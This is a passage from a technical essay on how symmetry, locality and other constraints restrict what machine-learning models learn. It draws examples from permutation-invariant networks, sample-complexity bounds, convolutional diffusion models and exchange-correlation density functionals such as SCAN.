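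f(x₁, …, x_M) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_M)).

Their proof covers inputs from a countable set, and real-number inputs when the set has a fixed size. For five bits, φ can leave each bit unchanged, and ρ is then any table of six outputs, which gives the 64 functions counted earlier. For two real numbers, φ(x) can be the pair (x, x²). The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁² + x₂² determine the two numbers apart from their order, so every function that ignores order is some function ρ of the two sums, with no further restriction on ρ.

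*Universal approximations of permutation invariant/equivariant functions by deep neural networks* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for models with exponentially fewer free parameters than usual. A network with fewer parameters can still represent a large family of functions.

Stacking layers also weakens locality as a restriction on the whole network, although each layer remains local. A window of three lets information move one place in each direction per layer, so after 50 layers every output can depend on all 100 inputs. Shift equivariance, by contrast, holds however many layers there are.

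Some architectures exclude more functions than their symmetry requires. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025) notes that if a family of networks gives two inputs the same output whatever the weights, the family cannot approximate any function that tells those inputs apart. For example, the most common graph networks update each point using only its neighbours, so if all points start out alike, these networks cannot distinguish a ring of six points from two rings of three. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) therefore defines universality relative to the inputs that an architecture can distinguish. This extra narrowing comes from how the network works, and it is harmful for chemists, who care about the difference between one ring and two.

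According to *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (2018), finite models can be exactly invariant and still universal for compact groups, including infinite ones such as rotations. For shifts by any distance across an unbounded plane, a finite model can only be approximately invariant or equivariant.

### Functions on orbits

The general theorem behind these counts is that an invariant function is the same thing as an arbitrary function on the set of orbits. An invariant function gives one output to all the inputs in an orbit, so it assigns an output to each orbit. In the other direction, any assignment of outputs to orbits defines an invariant function. If there are q possible outputs, the number of invariant functions is

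q^(number of orbits).

The 32 inputs of the five-bit function form six orbits under reordering, so 2⁶ functions are invariant under reordering. For continuous functions, the theorem also requires continuity on the set of orbits.

Under equivariance, we similarly choose an output for one member of each orbit, and the group determines the rest. But any transformation that leaves the input unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. No output satisfies this for four bits with two 1s, because flipping all the bits and then reordering them can restore the input, while the output has to flip.

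The five-bit case is unusual because it has more transformations than inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, while quarter turns and reflections form a group of only 8. Invariance under this group reduces the number of yes-or-no functions from 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ to roughly 2 to the power 2⁹⁷. Each remaining function still has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ independent outputs.

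Adding more invariances merges orbits, but it cannot narrow the set to a single useful function. If all the inputs merge into one orbit, only constant functions are left. The strongest requirement that still allows a correct yes-or-no diagnosis is invariance under every rearrangement of slides that preserves the correct answer. This group has two orbits, the slides with cancer and the slides without, and four functions remain: the correct diagnosis, its opposite and two constants. Two labeled slides, one of each kind, would then be enough to identify the correct diagnosis. But to write down this group, we would already have to know which slides belong together, which is nearly the whole problem.

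### Ten identical atoms

The energy of a group of atoms has more symmetry than most functions that people want to learn. Suppose we want the energy of ten identical atoms, with no outside forces, as a function of their 30 position coordinates. Moving or rotating the whole group does not change the energy. We can remove three coordinates for movement and three for rotation, which leaves an unknown function of 24 variables.

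This agrees with the general formula for the dimension of the set of orbits, which Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, give as

dimension of the inputs − dimension of the group + smallest dimension of the transformations that leave some input unchanged.

For ten atoms this is 30 − 6 + 0 = 24. The third term is zero because no continuous family of shifts and rotations leaves a typical arrangement unchanged.

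Relabelling identical atoms does not change the energy either. Ten atoms can be relabelled in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so this invariance makes the set of different arrangements smaller by that factor, but it does not remove any variables.

Physicists often make a further assumption, that the energy is a sum over pairs of atoms,

E = Σ V(r_ij),

where r_ij is the distance between atoms i and j. There are 45 pairs but only one unknown function V, and it depends on a single variable.

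To compare these steps, we can imagine storing the energy in a table with ten values for each variable.

| Restriction added | Variables | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10³⁰ |
| Shifts and rotations | 24 | 10²⁴ |
| Relabelling | 24 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sum over pairs | 1 | 10 |

The sum over pairs reduced the table most, by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, compared with a million for shifts and rotations and 3.6 million for relabelling. This holds whatever the order of the steps. If we start with the sum over pairs and impose no symmetry, we need 45 functions of six coordinates each, or 45 million entries. The symmetries then reduce these to 10 entries.

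The symmetries are exact, but the sum over pairs is an approximation. It works well for argon, whose atoms barely affect one another's electrons, and badly for silicon, where the energy of two bonds depends on the angle between them. The next step would be to add a sum over triples, which needs an unknown function of three distances. Continuing up to all ten atoms would bring back every function that the symmetries allow. Stopping at pairs is a truncation that no symmetry justifies, like the limit on derivatives in Lovelock's theorem.

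### How much data an invariance saves

If invariances leave too many functions, examples must narrow the set further. Mathematicians have calculated how much a known invariance reduces the number of examples needed. Their most precise results are for kernel ridge regression, a method that chooses a function by minimising its squared error on the examples plus a penalty for roughness.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider inputs from a compact space M without a boundary, such as a sphere, and a compact group G that acts smoothly on it. The correct function must be invariant and have s derivatives in a suitable average sense, with s greater than d/2, where d is the dimension of the set of orbits M/G. The method must also consider only invariant functions. For n random examples whose outputs contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared error beyond the noise is at most

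C × (σ² vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here vol(M/G) is the volume of the set of orbits, and C depends on d, s and how rough the correct function is. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate for every such function.

A finite group changes only the volume, which it divides by the group's size, |G|, provided every member except the identity moves some input. This is equivalent to having |G| times as many examples. A continuous group also lowers the dimension d, so the error falls faster as n grows, though the improvement in speed can be modest. To reduce the bound tenfold, we need 10^(1 + d/2s) times as many examples. With s = 30, lowering d from 30 to 24, as for the ten atoms, reduces that factor from about 32 to about 25. Lowering d to 1 would reduce it to about 10.4.

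The full factor of |G| may appear only when there are already a great many examples. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, study inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a group that permutes the coordinates. They compare an ordinary kernel with the same kernel averaged over the group:

ordinary kernel: error ≤ C (1/n)^(2αr/(2αr + 1))

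invariant kernel: error ≤ C (ν/n)^(2αr/(2αr + 1)).

The constant C is the same in both. The number α, which must exceed 1, measures how quickly the kernel's capacity for fine detail falls off. The number r, which must exceed (α − 1)/2α, measures how smooth the correct function is relative to the kernel. The correct function must be invariant, and the noise must have limited variance. The gain is 1/ν, and ν falls towards 1/|G| as n increases.

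Their proof of the full gain also requires a minimum n, which is (C′|G|)^α when r = ½, where C′ is another constant. Ignoring that constant, this is more examples than the group has members, so a group as large as the relabellings of ten atoms would require millions. Bietti and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work in which the dimension d grows with the number of examples. There, even a group whose size is exponential in d may reduce the number of examples needed only by a power of d.

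Invariance also does not remove the main difficulty of learning in many dimensions. Suppose we know only that the correct function is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. With or without the invariance, the error falls as n^(−2/(d + 1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, halving the error takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times as many examples. Invariance under cyclic shifts divides the number needed by at most 100.

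These gains depend on which inputs occur. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) finds that a family's empirical Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of its capacity to fit random labels, has the same upper bound with and without invariance. A gain that depends on |G| requires further assumptions about the distribution of inputs. An invariance saves examples because the learner doesn't need to see the same thing in several versions. If every slide in a laboratory has the same orientation, those versions never occur, so rotation invariance saves no examples.

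Until recently, most guarantees assumed that every transformed version of an input was equally likely, and that the group was compact. Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, first released in October 2025, remove both assumptions. They use a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. P is the distribution chosen before seeing the n examples and Q the one chosen afterwards. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

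true error ≤ error on the examples + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1)].

KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. Beck and Ochs replace every function with its average over the group and prove that this never increases KL(Q‖P), because averaging discards some of the differences between functions. They cannot weight all boosts or unlimited shifts equally, so they weight each transformation by how often it occurs in the data.

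The smaller KL term alone doesn't make the averaged functions accurate. But averaging cannot increase the true error if the correct function has the same symmetry and the loss is convex and unaffected by the group. The proof also assumes that no transformation except the identity leaves any input unchanged. This is false for reorderings of five bits, since every reordering leaves 11111 unchanged.

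In eight comparisons with ordinary networks, Beck and Ochs found that symmetry lowered the bound on the error rate by 10 to 34 per cent. The bounds were still loose. For handwritten digits rotated in the plane, the symmetric network's bound was 0.505 and its measured error rate was 0.219. For one set of photographs the bound was 1.33, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

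Building a true invariance into a network's architecture mainly reduces the data it needs for training, so developers with enough data can leave it out. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) notes that recent work on protein folding and molecular shapes has done this, training ordinary networks on transformed copies of the examples instead.

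## Experiments on trained networks

A vast number of functions can share even a true invariance, and training selects one of them. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) works out which one for one family of image generators. Starting from equivariance and locality, the paper derives a formula that needs no neural network and compares its images with those of trained networks.

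### Diffusion models and the score

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Its training runs the other way. We take a training image φ₀, shrink its pixel values and add random noise η:

φ = √a φ₀ + √(1 − a) η.

The number a falls from 1, where the image is clean, to 0, where only noise remains. The network estimates the noise in φ, and training minimises the mean squared error. The best estimate is the average of all the noise that could have produced φ. Up to a factor, this average is the score, the direction in which a small change to φ raises its probability fastest. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score while a rises back to 1.

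For a finite training set, we can write down the exact score:

s(φ) = Σᵢ wᵢ (√a φᵢ − φ) / (1 − a),

where φᵢ is the i-th training image and wᵢ is the probability that φ is a noisy version of it. Each term pulls φ towards one training image. The weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2(1 − a)), where dᵢ is the distance from φ to √a φᵢ. Suppose 1 − a has fallen to 0.01, and two training images lie at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2. The nearer one then has about 22,000 times the weight of the other. Moving closer to an image increases its weight, which strengthens the pull, so the process ends at an exact copy of one training image.

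A network that reached the lowest possible training loss could therefore only reproduce its training set. Real diffusion models produce new images, so something must keep them from reaching that minimum.

### The best score under each constraint

Kamb and Ganguli proposed that the obstacle is the convolutional architecture, which makes a network local as well as equivariant under shifts. In a local network, the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the input around that pixel. They found the function with the smallest mean squared error under each constraint alone and under both together.

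If equivariance is the only constraint, the function's output for one noisy image determines its outputs for all shifted copies of that image. That output must therefore be the one that works best on average over all the copies. The resulting function is the exact score for a larger training set that contains every shifted copy of every training image, so the model can generate only shifted copies of training images.

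If locality is the only constraint, we can treat each pixel separately, because the squared error is a sum over pixels. The best estimate for a pixel is still a weighted average over training images, but the weights now depend only on how closely the patch around that pixel matches the patch at the same position in each training image. Distant pixels can therefore take their values from different training images. The result is a collage of pieces of training images, each in its original position.

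Under both constraints, a pixel's position no longer matters, so the weights cover every patch p from every position in every training image:

s(φ) at x = Σ_p w_p (√a p₀ − φ(x)) / (1 − a).

Here p₀ is the central pixel of patch p, and w_p compares p with the patch around x. Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting procedure the equivariant local score machine. It uses the training images and a patch size but requires no training.

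They also proved that if the process converges, each pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact score and the best equivariant score can each generate only these two images, the latter because shifting a plain image doesn't change it. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, however, any black-and-white image is a possible output if each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A lone white pixel on a black background is not possible, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. Vertical stripes are possible if each is at least two pixels wide. On a grid 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join, there are 4,870,846 such striped patterns, counting the two plain images.

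### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network. One, an eight-layer ResNet, computes each output pixel from a patch of at most 17 by 17 pixels. The other, a U-Net, shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, so its patch can cover the whole 32-by-32 image. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r² over 100 samples of starting noise, where 1 is a perfect match.

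| Training images | Network | Both constraints | Locality only | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Digits | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Clothing | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
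| Faces | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Photographs | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The exact score is a useful baseline because it shows how much agreement there is without the two constraints. Pictures of clothing resemble one another, so even a copied training image matches the U-Net's output with an r² of 0.80. The photographs are a harder test, and the constraints raise the r² with the ResNet's output from 0.42 to 0.95. These figures are for networks that took 150 steps to generate an image. With 20 steps, the 0.95 falls to 0.90, and nobody has explained why.

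Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size on the trained networks, because the constraints do not determine it and they had no way to predict it in advance. At each noise level, they compared each network's noise estimates with the formula's for a range of patch sizes and chose the best match. The patch starts large and shrinks to 3 by 3 pixels as the image becomes clean. The formula therefore contains one fitted number per noise level, which is far too little information to encode the contents of 100 different images.

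The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a leg cannot depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere.

The U-Net trained on faces is an exception, since locality alone describes it better than locality and shift equivariance together. Convolutional networks usually treat everything beyond the edge of an image as zeros, which makes the edge detectable. The formula in the table allows for this near the edges, but a U-Net's patch is large enough to locate every pixel. In CelebA, eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every picture, so position is informative and shift equivariance would be a false constraint. The ResNet's smaller patch does not reach the edges from the middle of the image, and its faces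 are less well formed.

Attention layers violate locality because they let every part of an image influence every other part. For a U-Net with attention, the median r² is only 0.77, and dropping equivariance from the formula makes no difference. In most of these cases, the network seems to form a recognisable object from the patchwork that the formula predicts.

### What determined the function

Two constraints, together with the training objective and the training set, determined the function that the convolutional networks learned. The constraints alone allow any rule for turning a patch into a pixel. Minimising the squared error on the training images selects one of these rules. Without the constraints, the same objective and training set give a function that only copies the training images.

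Symmetry determines the free particle's Lagrangian up to one constant, which has to be measured. For a trained network, the training images take the place of measured constants. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, or about 154 million numbers in total.

These ingredients also determine a function that differs from the correct score. The correct score would describe all the pictures of trousers that might exist, and nearly all of those have two legs. Kamb and Ganguli predict what a network computes, including its errors, so a close match shows that they have understood the network, even if the network is wrong.

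### Locality from the images

A U-Net's patch can cover the whole image, so its architecture does not force it to use patches of 3 by 3 pixels. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images.

They start from the best linear method for removing noise, the Wiener filter. It splits an image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together, and keeps a fraction

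λ² / (λ² + σ²)

of each component, where λ² is the component's variance in the training images and σ² is the variance of the noise.

A two-pixel image shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The components are the sum and difference of the pixels, each divided by √2, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. When the noise has variance 1, the filter keeps 66 per cent of the sum and 9 per cent of the difference. The estimate for the first pixel is then 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, these weights become 0.95 and 0.04. The neighbour therefore hardly affects the estimate when the noise is weak, even though nobody has restricted the filter to a patch.

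Lukoianov and colleagues then measured which input pixels affect a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar local patterns, close to the Wiener filter's, although nothing in the transformer's attention-based design requires locality. On centred faces, the patterns instead followed correlations between distant features, such as the two eyes, and depended on the output pixel's position.

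The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the images but kept the architecture. A letter W was added to every CIFAR10 image, in a colour chosen at random for each image, and a new U-Net was trained on the result. The W's pixels therefore varied together even when they were far apart. In the trained network, the pattern of influence took the shape of the W at low noise, where it would otherwise have shrunk to a small patch. The same convolutional architecture can therefore learn a nonlocal function when distant pixels in the training images are correlated.

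They also built their own formula, which keeps the weighted average over training images but replaces the square patches with masks calculated from correlations in the training set. It does not impose equivariance, which they found brought no improvement. The table gives the average r² between each method's outputs and those of a trained U-Net.

| Method | Photographs | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
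| Exact score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Masks from correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the table, a linear filter with no patches does better than the formula derived from locality and equivariance. The numbers can't be compared directly with Kamb and Ganguli's, because the U-Net is different and this version of r² becomes negative when a prediction is worse than a constant.

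The last row is the most relevant to whether anything determines a learned function. Two networks with the same architecture and training images, but different random starting weights, produce nearly the same picture from the same noise. Architecture, data and training procedure together therefore nearly determine the function. But for digits, the best formula accounts for only about half of what the second network reproduces, so nobody yet has a short description of what determines the function.

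Other papers disagree about the cause. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that trained networks depart from the exact score in similar ways, and attributed this to a bias towards local operations. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) agreed with Lukoianov and colleagues, and calculated that masking during training changes the locality by suppressing some of the correlations.

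### Same images, different architectures

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) tested whether image statistics alone explain the behaviour. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same noise. If image statistics alone were responsible, changing the architecture should matter little.

| Variant | Generated images |
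|---|---|
| Standard, with three shrinking steps | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four shrinking steps, so a larger patch | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two shrinking steps, so a smaller patch | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (convolutions that run side by side) | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges | Faces that ignore position |

Every variant used the same training data, so the data cannot explain the differences. The last two variants also had the same maximum patch size as the standard network, so locality cannot explain them either. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its architecture suits the true distribution of images.

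They support this with theorems about simpler networks. Only the mean and covariance of the training set affect what a linear network generates, which is images from a bell-shaped distribution with that mean and covariance. If the network is a polynomial of degree d, only averages of products of up to 2d pixel values matter. A network whose information passes through a layer of h numbers can generate only images that lie on an h-dimensional surface. When they trained such networks on the 1,000 faces, the one with h = 1,000 copied its training images, while those with h = 500 and h = 100 produced new ones.

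These results make the dispute look less like a contradiction. The learned function changed when Lukoianov and colleagues trained the same architecture on different images, and also when Levine and Weiss trained different architectures on the same images. The architecture determines which statistics of the data can affect the function, so changing either the architecture or the data can change what the network learns. Kamb and Ganguli's formula assumes that a network can represent any function of a patch, which a network with few channels cannot do. Levine and Weiss's evidence is less precise, however, because it comes mainly from inspecting sample images, and their training set of 1,000 faces is very small.

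Marion and Wu (2026) add training time to the list in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. They trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR10 images. The networks first generated new images and later began to copy the training images. The training time before copying was proportional to the number of training images, and larger networks began copying sooner. On this account, training on the datasets behind commercial image generators stops long before copying would start.

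This explanation applies to networks that could represent the exact score if they trained for long enough. It cannot fully explain Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, whose 17-by-17 patch prevents it from representing the exact score however long it trains. Marion and Wu did not vary the architecture. They regard the two explanations as complementary, since the architecture determines which functions a network can represent and training selects one of them.

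### An effective field theory of image generation

Kamb and Ganguli's formula is exact but unwieldy, because it involves every patch in the training set. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, simplify it with the method that particle physicists use for the Standard Model. They treat the image as a field φ, write its rate of change as a sum of all possible terms in φ and its spatial derivatives, and examine which terms remain.

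Shift equivariance requires each coefficient to be the same at every position. Locality justifies an expansion in derivatives. If the training images also have no preferred direction, and exchanging light and dark makes no difference, the first terms are

∂φ/∂a = D∇²φ + hφ³ + …

after a rescaling of φ that removes the term proportional to φ itself. Over long distances, terms with more derivatives or higher powers become negligible. In two dimensions, however, the cubic term shrinks no faster than the first one, so symmetry and truncation cannot remove it. Neogi and Iqbal use Kamb and Ganguli's formula for this step. It shows that the cubic term contains extra factors of a, which is close to zero when generation begins. What remains is the heat equation, with a single constant D.

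The equation predicts that early in the process, the correlation between two pixels a distance r apart depends only on r²/a. Neogi and Iqbal tested this on a convolutional network trained on two grids, one filled with 1s and the other with −1s. They plotted a measure of correlation against r²/a at several times, and the curves coincided beyond a few pixels. The curves also coincided for a network trained on digits, though less closely at long distances. Digits lack the assumed symmetries, which allows extra linear terms, but these terms do not affect how correlations spread.

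Their numerical check of D is weaker. For the plain grids, they calculate that a 5-by-5 patch should give D = 25, and they get the same value from the measured curve by taking its slope to be 1/(2D). But their general solution of the heat equation gives a slope of 1/(8D), which would make D about 6, between the values for patches 3 and 5 pixels wide.

As with the Standard Model, the simplicity depends on the regime. The heat equation holds only near the start of the process and over distances longer than a patch. Near the end, each part of the image moves towards its nearest training patch, and the full training set matters again. The equation's one constant describes how fast correlations spread, but not whether the image becomes a 3 or an 8.

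### Can data replace the constraint?

Kamb and Ganguli's calculation shows that the best equivariant score is exactly the same function as the best unconstrained score for a training set that contains every transformed copy of each image. An ordinary network that trained perfectly on all the copies would therefore learn the same function as an equivariant one. However, the ordinary network would have to learn to treat the copies alike, and a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 shifted copies.

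Transformed copies cannot replace locality in the same way. Shifting a black image and a white one never produces stripes, and neither does any other transformation that only moves pixels around within one image. But training on natural photographs can move a network towards both locality and symmetry without added copies. Lukoianov and colleagues trained a transformer with no built-in locality on CIFAR10. Its patterns of influence were still local, and the researchers describe such patterns as roughly the same at every pixel. On faces, where position matters, the patterns were no longer uniform. The networks appear to learn a symmetry only to the extent that their training images have it.

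Two scaling studies compare learning a symmetry with building it in. In 2024 Johann Brehmer and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer, one equivariant by construction and one not, to predict the motion of interacting rigid bodies. They varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the number of examples. The equivariant networks needed fewer examples. Training the ordinary networks on randomly transformed copies of the examples, a method called augmentation, closed this gap given enough passes through the data. Even with augmentation, though, the ordinary networks were less accurate than equivariant networks trained with the same amount of computation, at every amount tested.

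In October 2025 Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh reported a stronger advantage for neural force fields, which are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Errors in such studies usually follow a power law,

error = A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are fitted constants. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that α depends on the architecture. It was larger for equivariant networks, and larger still for those that represent directions in more detail, so the benefit of symmetry grew with scale.

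Whether a constraint changes A or α determines whether more computing power will eventually make it unimportant. If two architectures differ only in A, the unconstrained one can match the other's error with a fixed multiple of the computation, but if they differ in α, that multiple grows with the amount of computation. With exponents of 0.20 and 0.25, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation would widen the ratio of their errors by a factor of about 1.4. The savings in training examples from finite and continuous groups differ in a similar way.

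These studies do not settle the question for every task. Rigid bodies and atoms obey rotational symmetry exactly, so an equivariant network can still represent the correct function, but the symmetries of photographs are only approximate. The fitted power laws also need not hold beyond the range the experiments covered. On present evidence, augmentation can make up for a missing symmetry but requires more computation, and for force fields the extra computation grows with scale. Augmentation is also inexact, because it trains a network to respect the symmetry only on inputs like its training examples, whereas a built-in symmetry holds for every input.

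## Density functionals as a test of fixing an unknown function by constraints

For more than sixty years, chemists and physicists have been approximating an unknown function that gives part of the energy of the electrons in a molecule or solid. Nobody has a usable formula for it, but theorists have proved many of its properties. Slower methods also give accurate energies for small molecules, so researchers can check each approximation against them. The proved properties and accurate energies make this function an unusually good test of how far constraints can go.

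### An exact functional without a formula

Solving the equations of quantum mechanics for N electrons means finding a function of 3N coordinates, and the computation required grows exponentially with N. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest possible energy depends only on the electron density n(r), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point r. A functional is a rule that turns a whole function, such as n, into a single number.

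The following year Kohn and Lu Sham split the energy into parts. A computer can calculate most of them, such as the electrons' attraction to the nuclei and their ordinary electrical repulsion. The remainder is the exchange–correlation energy, E_xc[n]. Exchange arises because electrons with the same spin stay apart even without electrical repulsion, and correlation arises because that repulsion also keeps electrons apart. E_xc is the same functional for every molecule and material, so one good formula would work for all of them.

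Many approximations are semilocal, which means that they have the form

E_xc[n] = ∫ n ε(n, ∇n, τ) d³r.

The energy per electron at each point, ε, depends only on the density, its gradient ∇n and the kinetic energy density τ at that point. Chemists call a functional with all these ingredients a meta-GGA, and one without τ a GGA. The exact functional is nonlocal, so it is not among the candidates, and constraints can at best lead to a good approximation.

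### Three exact constraints

If we compress a density uniformly by a factor γ, so that n_γ(r) = γ³n(γr), the exchange energy grows in proportion:

E_x[n_γ] = γE_x[n].

For the simplest candidates, this form of equivariance nearly determines the functional. Suppose the exchange energy is ∫ f(n) d³r for some unknown function f. Compression multiplies the density by γ³ and divides volumes by γ³, so the rule requires f(γ³n) = γ⁴f(n). The only solution is a constant times n^(4/3). Physicists get the constant from the uniform electron gas, an idealised cloud of constant density whose exchange energy they can calculate exactly. The constant is −¾(3/π)^(1/3), or about −0.74 in atomic units.

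If the gradient can also matter, the rule leaves much more open:

E_x[n] = ∫ n ε_unif(n) F(s) d³r, with s = |∇n| / [2(3π²)^(1/3) n^(4/3)].

Here ε_unif is the exchange energy per electron of the uniform gas, and s is a dimensionless gradient. The enhancement factor F can be any function of s. As with the pendulum, scaling has removed one variable and left an unknown function of another. In a meta-GGA, F also depends on α, a dimensionless version of τ.

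The spin-scaling rule relates exchange in magnetic and non-magnetic systems. If n↑ and n↓ are the densities of electrons with each spin,

E_x[n↑, n↓] = ½E_x[2n↑] + ½E_x[2n↓].

Exchange acts only between electrons of the same spin, so each spin contributes separately. Each contribution is half the exchange energy of a system in which both spins have that spin's density. A designer therefore needs to find the exchange functional only for equal spin densities. For a hydrogen atom, which has one electron, this rule makes the n^(4/3) estimate 26 per cent larger than for the same total density split equally between the spins.

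Elliott Lieb and Stephen Oxford proved a lower bound, which designers often use in the form

E_xc[n] ≥ 2.27 ∫ n ε_unif(n) d³r.

Both sides are negative, so exchange and correlation together can lower the energy by at most 2.27 times the simple estimate. Designers usually enforce this bound by keeping the enhancement factor below 2.27 at every point. Pederson and Burke (2023) point out in *The difference between molecules and materials* that such pointwise conditions guarantee the bound but are stricter than necessary, because the theorem applies only to the total.

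### SCAN and the freedom that 17 constraints leave

*Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional* (Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew, 2015) introduced SCAN, the first meta-GGA to satisfy all 17 known exact constraints that a meta-GGA can. Six concern exchange, six correlation, and five the two together. For example, the correlation energy must never be positive and must be zero for a single electron.

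The constraints tightly restrict the exchange factor F(s, α) in certain limits. At α = 0, where a single orbital accounts for the density, F cannot exceed 1.174. Near α = 1, where the density varies slowly, F must match a known series in s² and 1 − α. When s is very large, F must fall as 1/√s. Between these limits the constraints do not determine F, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there are "still infinitely many ways to satisfy these constraints".

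The designers joined the limits with exponential functions of their own choosing, then adjusted the remaining constants to fit reference systems, which they call appropriate norms. These include hydrogen and helium atoms, heavier rare-gas atoms, two argon atoms squeezed far closer together than normal, and the surface of an idealised metal. None of the reference systems contains a chemical bond. The paper tabulates 17 constants, and it is a coincidence that there are also 17 constraints. Constraints fix 6 of the constants, reference systems fix 10, and the designers chose the last one to make the functional smooth.

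The reference systems even affect which constraints hold. Pederson and Burke raised one constant from 0.029, which the designers had fitted to a two-electron ion, to above 0.2. The functional then violated an inequality for how correlation changes under compression, although it still satisfied the other conditions they tested.

The table gives mean absolute errors from the SCAN paper. Energies are in kilocalories per mole. Breaking a typical covalent bond takes around 100 kilocalories per mole, and chemists aim for errors below 1. Lattice constants, the spacings of atoms in crystals, are in ångströms.

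| Functional | 223 molecules | Reaction barriers | Weak bonds | Lattice constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | 83.7 | 15.4 | 2.3 | 0.081 |
| PBE, a GGA built from constraints | 22.2 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 0.059 |
| TPSS, an earlier constrained meta-GGA | 5.8 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 0.043 |
| SCAN | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.016 |
| M06-L, with 35 constants fitted to chemical data | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.069 |

M06-L does best on the kinds of molecular data its designers fitted it to, but it is worse than PBE for crystals. SCAN does well on both molecules and crystals without being fitted to molecular data, although it still predicts reaction barriers poorly. Comparing SCAN with TPSS does not show how much of SCAN's improvement is due to constraints, because SCAN added four constraints and several reference systems at the same time.

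SCAN also has a practical defect. *Benchmark tests of a strongly constrained semilocal functional* (2016) notes that for atoms the derivative of SCAN's energy density can oscillate near α = 1, which makes results sensitive to the grid of points on which a computer evaluates the integral. A 2020 revision, r²SCAN, smooths the function there but no longer reproduces the fourth-order term of the series for slowly varying densities. Its developers built another version that restores the term, and found that r²SCAN seems to be more accurate in general.

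So a true constraint can make an approximation worse. A semilocal formula has limited flexibility, and making it exact in one limit can make it less accurate elsewhere. Averaging a function over a true symmetry, by contrast, never increases the mean squared error.

### Better energies, worse densities

In 2017 Michael Medvedev and colleagues tested 128 functionals on the electron densities of 14 atoms and ions. They found that energies had kept improving, but that densities had become worse in recent functionals with many fitted constants. Because the exact functional gives both the right energy and the right density, they concluded that the field was no longer moving toward it.

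*Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (Chen, Truhlar and He, 2026) explains how fitting can have this effect. A calculation finds the density that minimises the approximate energy. Near a minimum, the energy changes only as the square of a change in the density, so errors in the density have little influence on a fit to energies. Errors can also cancel. If a functional gives an energy 5 units too high at the exact density, and moving to a wrong density lowers it by 5, the final energy is correct.

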